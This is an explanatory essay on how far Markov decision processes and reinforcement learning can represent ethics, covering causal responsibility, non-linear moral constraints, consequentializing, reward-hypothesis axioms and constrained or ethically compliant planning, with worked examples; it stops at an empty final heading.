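# Limits of Markov Decision Processes for Ethics: Causal Responsibility, Non-linear Constraints, and Moral Rules versus Ethical Judgement

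## What a Markov decision process is and the three complaints against it

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Richard Bellman developed it in the 1950s. It is named after Andrey Markov, who studied random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Engineers have since used MDPs to plan for rescue robots, planetary exploration and self-driving cars. The model also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. According to Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, all reinforcement learning builds on MDPs and their variants.

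An MDP has no moral content of its own, but researchers who want a machine to act ethically often start from one and then have to express what they want in its terms. Critics have made three complaints about how much of morality an MDP can express.

### The parts of the model

*States* are the situations that the model distinguishes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty cans and has two states, battery high and battery low. *Actions* are the choices available in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (only when the battery is low) go back to its charger. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may stay low or run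 out, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, here one point per can and minus three for a rescue.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and most versions of the model shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point now counts as 1, a point at the next step as 0.9, and a point at the step after that as 0.81. This gives near rewards more weight than distant ones, and it keeps the total finite when the process never ends. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onwards:

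V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy π picks in state s, R is the reward for it, T is the probability of arriving in the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

The textbook leaves the can robot's probabilities as letters, so this example uses invented numbers. A search brings two cans on average and a wait brings one. Searching on a high battery runs it low half the time, and searching on a low battery ends in a rescue 30% of the time. On a low battery, searching therefore earns an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points immediately, while recharging earns nothing immediately but leads to more reward later. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always searches has a value of about 11.8 from a high battery and 9.9 from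 a low one, while a robot that recharges when the battery is low and otherwise searches has 13.8 and 12.4. No policy does better than this second one in either state, so it is *optimal*. Designers who know the transition and reward functions can compute such a policy directly. If they don't know them, a reinforcement learning agent can estimate one from experience.

A Markov decision process assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto advise treating this as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process, so the state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, one hospital robot might have promised a patient last night not to disturb them, while another promised nothing. If the state records only the hour and the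 patient's chart, the two robots are in the same state, and the same policy has to treat them alike. Designers can fix this by adding the promise to the state, which is called state augmentation.

The reward also carries an assumption, which the textbook calls the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Sutton and Barto grant that the framework may not represent every decision problem usefully, and one of their exercises asks the reader to look for exceptions.

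### Occupancy measures and the single scale

A second way to write what an MDP agent maximizes uses the *occupancy measure*, which is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. Much of the argument about ethics is easier to follow in this form.

Imagine a care robot on a night ward. Its model has one state, which recurs at every step: a dose of medicine is due and the patient is asleep. The robot can wake the patient or let the patient sleep. With a discount factor of 0.9 the steps count as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and these add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Whatever the policy, then, it has ten discounted visits to divide between two actions. If the robot wakes the patient with probability 0.3, the occupancies are 3 for waking and 7 for letting sleep, and the expected return is

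3 × (reward for waking) + 7 × (reward for letting sleep).

Nothing else about the policy affects the return. One can also recover the policy from the counts, since 3 out of 10 is the probability of waking.

In a model with many states, the return is still the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its reward. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) uses this form in a linear program, which searches for the non-negative occupancies that give the highest return and are consistent with the transition function. They are consistent if the total occupancy of each state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. On the ward, the total must equal 1 + 0.9 × the total, which again gives 10.

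Maximizing a weighted sum pushes an agent to extremes. If a robot earns 1.01 for each step in which it wakes the patient and 1 for each step in which it lets the patient sleep, then over ten steps always waking the patient earns 10.1, never waking the patient earns 10, and any mixture earns something in between. If waking earns only 0.99, the best robot never wakes the patient. A mixture is optimal only if the two rewards are equal.

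The sum also requires every good and bad to be on one scale. Waking the patient delivers a dose but breaks a night's rest, perhaps against the patient's wishes. Suppose the designer values the dose at 4 and the disturbance at minus 3. The agent receives only the total of 1, the same reward as for an action that does a little good and disturbs nobody. As Nashed and colleagues put it, a regular MDP converts all outcomes into the same "unit", however large and descriptive its state space and whomever the outcomes affect. They conclude that enough later reward will always make the agent accept a given penalty now, whatever the penalty represents. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, find it strange that a reward function allows only one respect in which an act can be good or bad. A cigarette gives the smoker pleasure but harms their health, and people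 ordinarily treat these as different kinds of reasons, not as numbers that can always be added.

### The three complaints

Most attempts to put ethics into reinforcement learning have stayed close to the standard model. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the papers in the area and found that most changed either the reward function or the policy function. In most papers, the researchers also never stated explicitly which ethics they were trying to implement. The complaints against the model come from several fields, including research on causality, planning algorithms and moral philosophy, and a reader can accept one complaint without accepting the others.

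**Causation is only implicit.** Herlau (2022) observes in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* that people usually describe what is morally permissible in causal language, such as whether the act brought about the outcome and whether the agent could have anticipated it. An MDP does not represent these things separately. Its only information about causes is in the transition probabilities, which combine the effects of everything in the world apart from the agent's own action. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defends this as reasonable for studying a single agent, because it makes no difference to that agent whether other people's decisions come from a sophisticated policy or from chance, so long as the probabilities are accurate. Critics reply that assigning blame requires more than accurate probabilities. For example, the patient on the ward might wake one night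 in five even when the robot leaves them alone, because of a nurse, a noise or a bad dream. If the patient is awake this morning, that probability does not identify what woke them.

Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts*, make a similar objection to ethical planning in general, not only to MDPs. They object to programs that compare the world before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. In their example, a runaway trolley threatens several people and the agent can divert it, but a hitman shoots one of them first. Such a program would attribute that death to the agent. *MoralityGym* (2026), a more recent benchmark that presents decision-making agents with moral dilemmas, includes a norm against causing harm by personal action but still leaves norms about responsibility and counterfactuals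 to future research.

**Some moral demands are not linear.** Svegliato and colleagues treat a moral principle as a test that sorts policies into moral and immoral ones. They call the principle linear if it can be written as one or more limits on weighted sums of occupancies. Their own examples are linear, though they mention utilitarianism and Kantianism as theories for which a designer could use non-linear principles. In the ward example, a non-linear demand would arise if the hospital wanted either always to wake the patient or never to do so, because it thinks nobody should have this decided by chance each night. Occupancies of 10 and 0 pass, and so do 0 and 10, but 5 and 5 fail. Any linear limit that allows the first two also allows every mixture of them, including 5 and 5, so no collection of linear limits can express this demand. Strict rankings of norms raise a related worry, since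 no quantity of a lower good is supposed to make up for the loss of a higher one. In experiments with *MoralityGym*, which ranks its norms in this way, existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often failed.

**Following a code is mistaken for ethics.** Nashed and colleagues report that researchers on ethical decision making consider a system ethical when its behaviour aligns with a set of rules, whether people wrote the rules or the system learned them. The objection is that following rules is only part of ethics. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *Embedded ethics*, distinguish ethics from a moral code, which states what is right or wrong, and from norms, which state what is compulsory or prohibited. Citing the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, they describe ethics as mostly a process of thought, in which one raises questions and considers each situation individually to find the fairest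 decision. If they are right, a robot that wakes every patient for every dose because a rule requires it has followed the rule but has not necessarily acted ethically.

### Moral code, ethical judgement and four positions

Writers do not agree on how "morality" differs from "ethics", or whether it does. Knoks and Slavkovik use "moral" and "ethical" side by side, as shorthand for more exact terms such as "morally right" and "morally good". Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, separate the two within the model. Their "morals" are values that a transition can promote or demote, such as prudence or greed, and their "ethics" is how the agent decides in light of those values, first causing the least harm and only then doing the most good. In a longer French version, *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (2023), they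 trace the distinction to earlier work in computational ethics and acknowledge that others may criticize or refine it. *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a report from the ETHICAA project, draws the distinction differently, assigning morals to a theory of the good and ethical principles to a theory of the right.

From here on, *moral code* means the law-like part of morality: duties, prohibitions and permissions that apply to an agent from outside. *Ethical judgement* means the agent's own weighing, interpreting and revising of values and reasons, including where no rule settles the case. Some of the terms above are used differently. Stojanovski and colleagues call "least harm first" ethics, but it belongs to the moral code as defined here because the designers choose that rule before the agent acts.

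Responses to the complaints fall into roughly four positions. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, hold that the standard approach is already general enough to describe an idealized ethical agent. Svegliato and colleagues would use the reward only for the task and make ethics a separate constraint on the policy, much as a constrained MDP sets fixed limits on expected costs. Herlau wants the agent to have a structural causal model as well, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, so that it can avoid causing harm. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier hold that ethics is more than a code, because someone still has to question each situation and work out what would be fairest.

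## The case that rewards and states can carry ethics

A defender of the standard model can put whatever makes an act better or worse into the reward, and the facts that bear on that, such as a promise or a patient's wishes, into the state. The defence succeeds if the reward and state can represent everything that matters morally, and if an agent that maximizes the resulting reward behaves well.

### A hidden ethical utility

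Designers often cannot write down the right reward because they do not know exactly what people value. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman suppose there is one true ethical utility function and place it in a part of the state that the agent cannot see. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state, updates it after each observation, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Asking a person what they value becomes an ordinary action, whose drawbacks and benefits the agent can calculate.

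The first example, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, that baking people cakes is ethical and that killing people is ethical. It can bake one cake, which earns 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which earns 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice earns 0. Baking immediately has an expected value of 0.5, and killing immediately has an expected value of 1.5. Asking first which act is ethical carries no penalty and leads to a reward of 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2, so the agent asks.

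Armstrong had used this problem to show how such an agent could go wrong. His agent maximized an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. It could foresee that an answer would change what it was maximizing, which could give it a reason not to ask. The POMDP avoids this because its objective stays fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. But an agent told "death" will still kill three people. The agent's ethics comes entirely from the list of hypotheses, their starting probabilities and the person who answers, and Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach the agent.

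Comparing 1 and 3 also requires a common scale, which neither hypothesis provides. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that adding up ethical rewards, each weighted by the agent's confidence in the theory behind it, is straightforward only if the theories share a scale, and it is often unclear how to create one. If the designer had valued the cake at 10, an agent that could not ask would bake instead of killing, because baking would have an expected value of 5 against 1.5 for killing.

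In their second example, the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it, and the robot is destroyed 70% of the time. The long route avoids the fire, but 5% of the time the object burns before the robot arrives. The long route then has a value of 5.7 whatever the person prefers, while the short route has a value of 6.5 if the person prefers the object and −11 if the person prefers the robot. Asking the person reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, and otherwise take the short route without asking.

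Their conclusion about the fire depends on an unstated condition. Asking improves on the long route by 0.8, and only if the person turns out to prefer the object. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking and no discounting, asking is worthwhile only if the robot thinks this preference is more than 62.5% likely. The two values for the short route also rest on different assumptions. The 6.5 includes the reward for delivering the object even when the fire destroys the robot, and the −11 does not. If a destroyed robot never delivers the object, the short route is worth at most −0.5 and the robot has no reason to ask. This is not an objection to POMDPs in general, but the robot's sensible behaviour depends heavily on the designer's numbers.

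The same is true of a more serious case. They argue that their agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it avoids very bad ways of gathering information. But the agent has to predict how bad the experiments would be before running any, so its candidate utility functions must already assign them very low utility.

### Recasting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

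The hidden-utility approach assumes that a correct utility function exists. Many moral theories do not seem to have one, because they count some acts as wrong even when they have the best outcomes. Philosophers have a method called *consequentializing*, which is meant to turn any moral theory into a form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome.

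Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method of taking the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and "build[ing] them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Douglas Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory.

The simple version of the recipe can conflict with common moral judgment when one wrong would prevent several others. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people would say that Abe should keep his promise, but two broken promises seem worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the usual repair, letting the ranking depend on the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome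 in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, while a bystander has no such reason to do so.

Brown proves that the method has limits. A theory fits his definition of consequentialism, on which right acts are those that maximize a single complete ranking of possible worlds, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
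- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Any theory that maximizes a ranking meets these conditions. Brown proves the converse by building a ranking from choices between two options. In this ranking, y is at least as good as x if y is right when only x and y are available. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair. Suppose that y is at least as good as x and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then only x is right between x and z, so by dominance z is wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, dominance would also make z wrong when only y and z are available, but z is right in that case. So y is wrong among the three, and the same reasoning applied to x and y shows that x is wrong too. All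 three options would then be wrong, which is impossible because the theory has no dilemmas. The ranking is therefore consistent, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

Some familiar theories fail the conditions. The rule that Abe should keep his own promises violates agent neutrality, and a theory with several absolute prohibitions can produce dilemmas. Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance says that an option is right if it yields at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the first two are both right, and no single ranking can produce both results.

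These limits matter less to a robot designer than to a philosopher. A reward function belongs to one agent, so it can follow Abe's ranking without implying that everybody shares it. Under the 80% theory, the best option is always permissible, so a robot that maximizes well-being never violates the theory, although its reward function doesn't show which other options were permissible. In a dilemma, the robot still has to act, and a reward function can rank the least bad option highest, but it can't represent that the option is still wrong.

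Philosophers have also tried to get around the limit on dilemmas. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible, while *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes five ways to construct consequentialist versions of such theories. However, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) holds that even standard theories such as Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist consequentializing.

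Another objection is that the method gets the explanation backwards. According to W. D. Ross, a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong. A designer may not mind this if the robot behaves correctly. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a similarly practical view and consequentializes his own theory only to apply decision theory when information is imperfect. But the most general version of the method ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of all impermissible alternatives, so someone has to know which acts are permissible before a reward function can encode the ranking.

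### From a ranking to a reward

Turning a ranking of outcomes into a reward function requires further assumptions. Brown ranks whole worlds and deliberately avoids assuming that the goodness of a whole is the sum of the goodness of its parts. An MDP agent, however, adds up rewards step by step and weights them by probability. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed this way.

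They describe a goal as a preference between *prospects*. A prospect assigns probabilities to histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They then list five axioms. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of prospects, even if it is that they are equally good. This excludes the view that some values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared at all. Transitivity excludes cycles by requiring that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

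Independence means that mixing each of two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which one is preferred. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. A limit on average harm can violate this. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to deliver as many doses as possible with at most one disturbance per night on average. The hospital prefers a plan with one dose and one disturbance to a plan with three doses and two disturbances, because the second plan exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the plan or does nothing that night, the hospital's preference reverses, because the second plan now averages 1.5 doses and one disturbance, which is within the limit, while the first averages only half a dose.

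Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This conflicts with absolute prohibitions. Let C be killing a patient, B a normal night, and A a normal night with a slightly better breakfast. Continuity then implies that some small chance of killing the patient is acceptable in exchange for a chance of the better breakfast. Dreier can put an absolute prohibition into a ranking by giving it lexical priority, so that no amount of any other good makes up for a violation. No ordinary reward function can do the same for every possible probability. An infinite penalty, which is roughly how *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the consequentialist version of an absolute ban on lying, does not help either. Any two policies with some chance of a lie would both have a value of minus infinity, so the agent could not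 prefer the one that lies less.

Together these four axioms guarantee a utility function u for whole histories, a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. The reward for a step could then simply be the change in utility that it brings, but it might depend on everything that happened before. For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it amounts to

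u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means that step t happens first and A follows, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it altogether, but it cannot reverse their order. The main theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

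u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for exactly those goals that meet the five axioms. Earlier, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks have no suitable reward in a given environment.

### Remembering a promise

A promise can reverse which of two continuations is better. The care robot earns a total reward of 1 for waking a patient to give a dose and 0 for letting the patient sleep, so waking is better. But if the robot promised earlier not to disturb the patient, letting the patient sleep is better, and this reversal violates temporal indifference.

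The standard repair is state augmentation. The designer splits the state "dose due, patient asleep" in two, one where the robot has promised not to wake the patient and one where it hasn't. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 5, waking the patient earns −4 in the first state and 1 in the second. Suppose the robot has made the promise on one night in ten. With the split, it wakes the patient only on the other nine nights and earns an average of 0.9 per night. Without the split, it has to treat all nights alike. Always waking the patient then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 and never waking the patient averages 0, so the robot always wakes the patient and breaks every promise.

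Bowling and colleagues give the same remedy for an agent that dislikes risk. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose the number it didn't receive, so it has to remember the first result. In both cases the agent needs only one more fact, and nothing about ethics prevents the designer from adding it.

Each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of states, so k facts multiply it by 2^k. Ten possible promises multiply the number of states by 1,024, and thirty multiply it by about a billion. A designer who does not know which facts will matter could keep the whole history instead, but 10 states and 4 actions give 40 combinations at each step, and therefore 40^10, or about 10^16, histories over 10 steps.

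Nashed and colleagues call this growth the curse of dimensionality and describe several ways to reduce it. For example, a planner can work only with the states it is likely to meet, or merge states and drop the less important details, but someone then has to decide which details are morally unimportant. The hidden-utility approach makes the computation harder still. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP that runs forever, and that even those with a fixed end are intractable in general. So although the state can in principle hold whatever history an ethical judgement needs, in practice the designer has to choose a small part of it in advance.

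### Making the ethical reward large enough

Even when the state includes the right facts, the agent may get more task reward by behaving badly. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) build an ethical reward from two parts in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The agent loses a point whenever it breaks a norm and gains up to a point for an action the designer considers praiseworthy. Blameworthy acts that no norm forbids earn 0.

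Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much weight such a reward needs. The agent maximizes

task reward + w × (norm penalties + praise)

They call a policy ethical if it achieves the best possible totals for both norms and praise. They want the agent to learn the ethical policy that does best at its task. They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy an ethical one that does best at the task. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical total than the ethical ones in some state, so it scores lower overall there once w is large enough. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer can use the largest weight that any of them requires.

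To find the smallest sufficient weight, their algorithm first collects the policies that are optimal for some positive w. It then keeps the two with the highest ethical totals and calculates when the more ethical one overtakes the other. They demonstrate this on the Public Civility Game, in which a piece of garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, push it aside or take it to a bin. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other step, while hitting the other agent costs 10 ethical points and using the bin earns 10. With later rewards discounted, three policies remain:

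| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage away without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last policy overtakes the middle one when w is greater than 0.7, because 0.59 + 2.4w is then greater than 1.43 + 1.2w. The researchers set w to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's values settled at those of the bin policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

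This result partly answers the worry of Nashed and colleagues that enough later reward will always make an agent accept a given penalty. They are right about a penalty that the designer fixes before knowing the rewards. But a designer who knows all the rewards and probabilities in a finite model can always set a penalty large enough for that model. Continuity still holds, so a small enough chance of a violation would still be worth taking, but no choice in the model offers a chance that small. If the task's rewards later increase, the designer has to recalculate the penalty.

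The guarantee also requires an ethical policy to exist, and one may not. Suppose a norm forbids a robot to enter a patient's room, but the most praiseworthy action is to rescue the patient from inside. No policy then has the best total for both norms and praise, so the theorem does not apply. Whether the weighted sum is higher for rescuing the patient or for obeying the norm depends on the numbers. The 2022 paper explicitly excludes moral dilemmas, so the method works best where the designer has already settled any conflict between values.

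### Penalties and reachable states

The theorem is about the policy the agent ends up with, not what happens while it learns. The agent in the Public Civility Game sometimes tried actions other than the one it currently rated best, so it could hit the other agent with garbage before it learned not to. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, objects more broadly that penalties change which paths an agent prefers but leave the bad states reachable. Basir argues that if a system can reach an unacceptable state, no objective can guarantee that it will never do so over a long period of operation, because exploration keeps giving the path some probability.

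Basir also accepts that designers can add memory to the state, but objects that this often obscures the state's meaning and makes the system harder to audit. He prefers Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. A place might stand for a backlog of cases awaiting human review, with one token for each case. Designers forbid certain arrangements of tokens and build the net so that no sequence of events can lead to them.

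A defender of MDPs can reply that using a Petri net also augments the state. Basir writes that "tokens encode execution history", and the arrangement of tokens at any moment is a state. A Petri net may be easier to read than a long list of variables, but a designer can also give an MDP's variables clear names and keep a separate count of the backlog.

The argument about reachability also assumes that the agent keeps exploring. An agent with an accurate model and a fixed policy never takes actions outside that policy, so it never enters a state that only those actions lead to. Basir's objection is stronger when the model is wrong or the agent keeps learning in use, as many deployed systems do. In that case, the designer can remove the dangerous action from the states where it could do harm, just as the can-collecting robot has no option to recharge when its battery is high. An MDP allows this,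 and removing the action makes the bad state unreachable if no other action or chance event leads there. But the designer is then no longer relying on the reward to prevent the harm.

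## Ethics as a separate constraint on the policy

If a designer removes a dangerous action from the model, the agent cannot take it, however much reward it would bring. Some researchers extend this idea to ethics. They use the reward only to describe the task, and they write a separate test to determine which policies are morally acceptable. The agent then follows the acceptable policy that earns the most reward.

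### Limits on expected cost

A common version of this approach is the *constrained MDP*, which research on safe reinforcement learning, including *MoralityGym*, often uses. Each step has one or more costs as well as a reward, and the designer limits the expected total of each cost:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value and d is the limit. An expected total cost, like an expected total reward, is a weighted sum of occupancies, so the limit is a linear constraint.

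Suppose that on the night ward, with its ten discounted visits, waking the patient earns 1 and causes one disturbance, while letting the patient sleep earns nothing. If the hospital allows an expected total of 4 disturbances, the best occupancies are 4 for waking the patient and 6 for letting the patient sleep, so the robot wakes the patient with probability 0.4.

A penalty in the reward cannot reliably produce this policy, because mixing the two actions is then optimal only if they tie, and if they tie, every other policy is optimal too. Unlike a penalty, the limit stays the same if the designer later doubles the reward for a dose. One drawback is that the robot now decides by chance whether to wake someone.

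### Ethically compliant autonomous systems

A constrained MDP limits only expected totals. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed a design that accepts any test of a policy as the ethical constraint, and they developed it fully a year later. Svegliato and colleagues keep ethics out of the reward because a small change to the reward can change behaviour a lot, and because a combined reward mixes the task and the ethics in ways that nobody has made explicit. Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that agents that learn from human feedback can offer no better justification for a decision than that it maximized the reward.

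An ethically compliant autonomous system has three parts:

- The *decision model* describes the task and contains no ethics. It is usually an MDP.
- The *ethical context* contains the information that the moral test needs, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The *moral principle*, written ρ, classifies every policy as moral or immoral.

The system looks for the policy π with the highest value among those for which ρ(π) is true. An engineer can therefore change the task while an ethicist works on the context.

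Svegliato and colleagues give three examples, each a simplified version of a moral theory. Their version of divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a divine being forbids it, uses a set of forbidden states:

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f

This requires the forbidden outcome to have a probability of exactly zero. If waking a patient has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fall, and the designer has forbidden falls, the robot is never allowed to wake anyone.

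Another example comes from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict with and outweigh each other. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance τ:

Σ d(s) J(s) ≤ τ, where J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [penalties for duties neglected in s′ + J(s′)]

Here d(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and J(s) is the expected total penalty from s onwards. In effect, this is a constrained MDP with a single cost.

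The formula does not discount later penalties, but Svegliato and colleagues' version in terms of occupancies does, because occupancies are discounted. With γ = 0.9, neglecting a duty 22 steps from now counts about a tenth as much as neglecting it immediately, so a robot could stay within its tolerance by neglecting the duty later. Without discounting, the total penalty can grow without limit in a process that never ends.

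The third example is based on virtue ethics, which holds that one should act as a virtuous person would. The designer records sequences of states and actions from a moral exemplar, and in each state the agent may take only actions that an exemplar took there. A state that no exemplar faced therefore has no approved actions. Every unapproved action must have an occupancy of 0. The published formula also limits each approved action to an occupancy of at most 1, which is too low for many problems. On the ward, the occupancies must add up to 10, so no policy would satisfy the constraint even if the exemplar had sometimes woken the patient and sometimes not. Raising the limit to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, would fix this.

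### Turning a principle into a constraint

To find the best policy that satisfies a moral principle, Svegliato and colleagues add the principle to the linear program for an MDP. They prove that a designer can write any moral principle as a constraint on occupancies by replacing the probability of an action in a state with the action's occupancy in that state divided by the state's total occupancy.

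For example, a rule that the robot may wake the patient with a probability of at most 0.4 becomes

(occupancy of waking) / (occupancy of waking + occupancy of letting sleep) ≤ 0.4

which simplifies to 0.6 × (occupancy of waking) − 0.4 × (occupancy of letting sleep) ≤ 0. This is a limit on a weighted sum, so the principle is *linear*. The *non-linear* rule that the robot must either always or never wake the patient becomes

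(occupancy of waking) × (occupancy of letting sleep) = 0

which multiplies two occupancies. For linear principles, including the three examples above, standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can find the best policy. Non-linear principles require non-linear programming, which is usually harder. The theorem guarantees only that a constraint exists, not that anyone can solve the resulting problem.

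The theorem also has an exception for states the agent never visits, where the occupancies are all zero and the ratio is undefined. If two robots differ only in whether they would attack an intruder, and neither ever meets one, they have the same occupancies, so no constraint on occupancies can distinguish them. A designer who cares about such cases can give every state a positive probability of being the starting state.

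### What the constraint costs and whether it helps designers

The *price of morality* is the largest difference in value, across all states, between the best policy without the constraint and the best moral policy. In the 2020 demonstration, a library robot took a longer route to avoid being too loud or too close to people, and the price of morality was 12.7, or 15.2%.

The 2021 simulations used a self-driving car that loses reward for the time it takes to cross a small city. Pedestrian traffic has a 20% chance of being heavy, and the car can drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table shows the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

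| Moral test | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

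Stricter tests reduce the policy's value more, as expected. With duties and a tolerance of 9, the car speeds with some probability on the first road, much as the ward robot wakes the patient with probability 0.4. The cautious exemplars and the longer list of forbidden states reduce the value by exactly the same amounts, because both let the car drive at normal speed in light traffic and make it slow down in heavy traffic. The simulations show that the method enforces whatever limits the designer chooses, but with these exemplars and forbidden states, divine command theory and virtue ethics no longer differ.

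Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car. The requirements let the car speed in light traffic or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per journey on average, and banned speeding in heavy traffic. Each expert programmed the car twice, once by changing the reward and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance. Every expert produced the best policy that met the requirements when using duties, but most of the policies made with rewards either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

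This is good evidence that a constraint is easier to get right than a reward, but the study was small and its task suited the constraint. The task limited violations to one on average, which a tolerance can express directly, while a reward would need a carefully chosen penalty and might still leave several policies tied. The study also gave the experts their moral requirements, so it did not test whether the method helps anyone decide what those should be.

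### The veil of ignorance

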